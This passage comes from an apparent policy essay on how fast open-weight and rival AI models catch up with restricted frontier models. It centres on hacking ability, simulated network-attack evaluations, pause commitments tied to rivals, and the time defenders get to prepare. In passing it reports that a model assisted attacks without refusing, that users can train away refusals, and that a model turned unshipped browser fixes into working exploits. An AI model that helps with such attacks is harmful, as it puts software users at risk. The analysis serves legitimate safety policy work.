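| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General capability | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Computer attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Computer attacks | 6 to 7 months |
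| December 2026 | Raschka | General capability | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon's Ergo |

Most of the differences probably come from the tests rather than from change over time. Open models seem to do better on general tests than on tests involving attacks or images. Public tests may also make open models look better than they are, since researchers found that these tests understated the gap by a factor of almost two compared with private ones.

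An open model can also be much less capable than the best closed model even when its lag in days is short. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on Raschka's count, but it scored 47 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 65 for the best public model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. If closed models improve suddenly, an open model can fall far behind within weeks.

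The gap may widen. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes estimates of a lag of up to nine months for Chinese models, which include most of the leading open ones. The United States has tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, and American developers are making distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, harder. Many in the industry believe that Chinese laboratories have relied on distillation, although several of them deny it. If they have, a developer that restricts a model can delay imitators in a way that OpenAI could not in 2019, because imitators need access to the model to collect its outputs.

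### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but did not offer it to the public. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that about 40 organisations had access, including the 12 members of Project Glasswing, a partnership for sharing security information. Anthropic expected another company to take six to 18 months to release a model with similar abilities. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House urged Anthropic not to give more organisations access.

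OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, within the same month. A week later the UK institute published results for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview on a simulated attack against a company network. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 computers, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview, the first model to finish it, did so in three of ten runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten. But GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on a range of shorter hacking tasks.

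If the tests are a fair guide, Anthropic's estimate was therefore wrong by at least five months. OpenAI must have been developing GPT-5.5 before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it was not responding to the announcement. Anthropic could not have known how far along OpenAI was, just as OpenAI could not find out in 2019 how far along the replications of GPT-2 were.

The match did not give everyone access to these abilities. OpenAI placed strict safeguards on the public GPT-5.5 and gave versions with fewer safeguards only to security specialists it had vetted. A second restricted model is much less useful to an ordinary criminal than a model they can download, though each additional provider adds another set of safeguards that someone may get around.

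### How much a matching score proves

Ten runs are too few for a close comparison. A model with a 10 per cent success rate would succeed at least twice in 26 per cent of ten-run tests, and a model with a 50 per cent success rate would succeed three times or fewer in 17 per cent. The institute's results are therefore consistent with a large difference between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview in either direction.

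More runs would settle which model is better at this one attack, but the simulation leaves out much of what attackers face. It has no human defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. When a model gets stuck, the institute cannot always tell whether the model lacks hacking skill or has lost track of a long plan. Two models with equal scores might perform very differently against a well-guarded network.

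A replication in Cottier's sense gives better evidence because it combines equal scores with an identical design. Two models with the same architecture and similar training probably share untested abilities, and equal scores from unrelated designs give less reason to expect this. Leahy's copy of GPT-2 showed that the design alone proves little, so a builder needs both equal scores and the same design.

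An exact copy may not matter, though, to someone deciding whether to keep a model restricted. An attacker who wants to break into a network can use any model capable of it, whether or not it resembles Mythos Preview in other respects. The useful comparison is therefore between the models' dangerous abilities, measured with many runs and several kinds of test.

The open-weight models still trailed on such comparisons. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for computer attacks at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The British and American bodies then jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, which helped with attacks without refusing. The Decoder reported that it beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models and could not complete the hardest stages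 of exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser.

### Restraint that depends on rivals

Developers have begun to make their safety commitments depend on what their competitors do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it intends to have in place as its models become more dangerous. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped an earlier pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

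This concerns developing new models rather than releasing weights, but the reasoning resembles the Brown group's and has the same weakness. If every developer pauses only while it is well ahead, those behind never pause, and the leader pauses no longer than its lead lasts. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI on the simulated network attack lasted less than a month, which would leave almost no time for a pause.

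A promise that depends on rivals can work better if the rivals make matching promises. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for such promises in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He proposed that laboratories let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for anyone else. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed with the call and promised to match that commitment.

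A company gives up little of its competitive position by admitting evaluators, so one laboratory can do it alone. It gives up more by slowing down, and neither company promised to do that by itself. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat, although he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. The unilateralist's curse applies to slowing down too, since the least worried developer can set the pace for the rest.

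An agreement among American companies would also leave out the Chinese developers of open-weight models. If these developers are three to seven months behind, they could catch up during a longer pause. But if they depend on distilling American models, they would slow down too once they had no newer ones to learn from. How long the American companies could safely pause therefore depends partly on how much of the Chinese developers' progress is independent of American models, which outsiders do not know.

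### What defenders can do with a few months

The case for restricting a model that others will soon match is that defenders can use the delay to prepare. The UK institute describes the lag of open-weight models as preparation time, when people with access to the best closed systems can act before the same abilities become available without safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor or ban its users, who can usually train away its refusals.

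The argument is stronger for computer attacks than it was for GPT-2, because the work of repairing a software flaw can be finished. If one of the 40 organisations used Mythos Preview to find a flaw and the program's maker repaired it, a model that arrived six months later could not exploit that flaw on any computer with the repair installed. In 2019 OpenAI hoped that platforms would learn to detect machine-written text and that readers would become more sceptical, tasks that could never be finished.

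GPT-5.5's quick arrival weakens this case less than it first appears to, because OpenAI restricted its model's hacking abilities too. Defenders' time to prepare ends when anyone can run a comparable model without safeguards. No published measurement shows an open-weight model at Mythos Preview's level. In October 2026, GLM-5.3 matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier, around or before the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Defenders may therefore have had at least half a year to prepare, even though Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI for less than a month.

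How much software makers gained from their head start depends on how quickly fixes reach users. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 could read security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped, and turn them into working attacks. It did this for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each, and the attacks required only one click from the victim. Attackers can therefore use a published fix to find the flaw while most people are still running the old version. Software makers who use their head start to find more flaws also have to shorten the time between publishing a fix and getting it installed, or some fixes will help attackers before they protect users.

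Access was also narrow. Forty organisations can protect widely used software, but a hospital or small company outside the group has to wait for its suppliers. When an open-weight model catches up, attacks will probably be cheap. At advertised prices, a long run on the institute's simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far.
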